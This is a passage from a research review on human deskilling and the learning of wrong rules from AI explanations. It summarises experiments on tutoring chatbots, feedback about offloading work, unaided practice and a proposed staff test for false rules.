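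The evidence for assistants that guide users with hints or questions is mixed. The hint-giving chatbot in the trial by Bastani and colleagues did no detectable harm. Richardson and colleagues describe a small study in which people did better on an immediate test after using a chatbot that answered every question than after using one that asked guiding questions, because most users of the guiding chatbot lost interest. In the two-year Khanmigo trial, a tutor designed to coach students produced no larger gains than ordinary practice software.

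A similar task could protect people from misleading reasons. A system could show its answer, ask the person to explain it, and only then show its own explanation. A student who had to say why "flowers" is the word to discard might find the right reason, and could then compare it with the false one about colours. None of the studies described here tested this order.

### Showing people how much they hand over

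People may ask an AI for answers without noticing how little of the work they are doing themselves. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested whether feedback about this would keep people practising. They had 704 people in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then solve six alone. During practice, most participants could use a chatbot that normally gave only guidance but gave the complete answer on request.

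After each practice problem, some participants read a short message about how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice next. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. Another group received both the messages and the points.

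| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Problems solved later, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI | 18% | 62% |
| AI with messages | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for using less help | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

About 38% of people who received only the messages asked for at least one complete answer, compared with 39% of those who had the AI alone. But people who received the messages were less likely to keep asking. After requesting one complete answer, they requested the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without the messages.

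Across the groups with and without points, people who received messages later solved about 5 percentage points more problems alone. This difference was significant in the one-sided test Maier and colleagues had planned (p = .030) but would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test. The points had no detectable effect on requests for answers or on later scores.

The group that used the AI without the messages did not do significantly worse than the group without AI, so there was no clear loss for the messages to reverse. The messages also do little about misleading reasons, because people asked for guidance about as often with them as without them, and guidance can contain false reasons too.

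### Practising without AI

For people who already have a skill, the obvious protection is regular work without AI. In a letter about the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off, in routine work or simulations, and keep separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees, combined with structured tests of competence.

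These are proposals, and it is unclear how much practice would be enough. Doctors in both the Polish and Japanese studies alternated between aided and unaided work, but the two studies had different results.

Practicing without AI on real patients puts them at risk, because the doctor may miss something the AI would have found. Simulations avoid that risk, but they may not reproduce the long, uneventful stretches in which attention drifts.

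Practice on ordinary cases does little to correct a wrong rule. A doctor who has learned that only ragged edges mean cancer needs to see cases that contradict the rule and then read a correct explanation.

### Testing for wrong rules

The same kind of case can show an employer whether staff have learned a wrong rule. A testing programme could work like this:

1. Collect the reasons that the AI gives most often, and have experts use independent evidence to decide which are wrong.
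2. For each wrong reason, find cases where it leads to a different answer from the right rule. For the rule about ragged edges, these would be cancers with smooth edges and harmless moles with ragged ones.
3. Add equally difficult cases where both rules give the same answer.
4. Test staff without AI before they start using it and at intervals afterwards, preferably alongside similar people who don't use it.
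5. Ask them to explain some of their answers.

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, for example, the AI always mislabelled samples with 60% dark cells, so the researchers could compare participants' errors on these samples with those on the mirror-image samples, which had 40%.

| Group, working alone | Errors on samples with 60% dark cells | Errors on samples with 40% dark cells | Overall accuracy |
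|---|---|---|---|
| Had used the AI without a warning | 24% | 6% | about 91% |
| Had never used the AI | 6% | 13% | about 94% |

The overall scores, which leave out samples with no correct answer, differ by only about 3 points. The errors differ much more clearly, because people who had used the AI mostly made its particular mistake.

A useful test can be fairly short. Suppose that, on cases where the right and wrong rules give different answers, people who know the right rule make errors 10% of the time, while people who often follow the wrong rule make errors 50% of the time. If an employer gives everyone ten such cases and follows up with anyone who makes at least four errors, this will catch about 83% of the second group and about 1% of the first. It would also pick out about 35% of people who are merely out of practice and get 30% of all cases wrong. Cases where both rules agree help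 distinguish these people from those who follow the wrong rule, because people who are out of practice do badly on those cases too.

Richardson and colleagues suggest another test that could help employers assess overseers. The tester disputes a person's answer partway through a task and sees whether the person addresses the objection or just gives in. An overseer who gives in easily may also give in to an AI's plausible reason, even if she has a sound rule of her own.

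The first step is the hardest, because experts have to know which of the AI's reasons are wrong. If the false reasons vary from case to case, people may become confused without learning a shared wrong rule that the test could detect. Staff may also remember the cases, so the employer needs a steady supply of new ones. If the test does detect a wrong rule, a trainer can use the AI's reason as an erroneous example and ask staff to find the mistake.

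### Which measures have faced right answers with wrong reasons

Among the experiments on these measures, only the comparison between showing and hiding explanations used misleading reasons with answers that were always right.

| Measure | Faults in the AI's help during the test | Test without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the explanation | Misleading reasons, always with right answers | Yes |
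| Warnings | Wrong answers on one type of sample, with no reasons | Yes |
| Contrastive explanations | Four wrong answers out of 14, with reasons supporting them | Yes |
| Evidence beside the answer | Half the verdicts wrong, with explanations supporting them for some people | No |
| Messages about offloading | None intended | Yes |

A direct test of the other measures could build on the architecture experiment. Everyone would see right answers with misleading explanations, but some people would first read a warning about false reasons, and others would have to give their own reason before seeing the AI's. The final test would include buildings for which the true and false rules give different answers. This would work only if the AI repeated the same false rule throughout.
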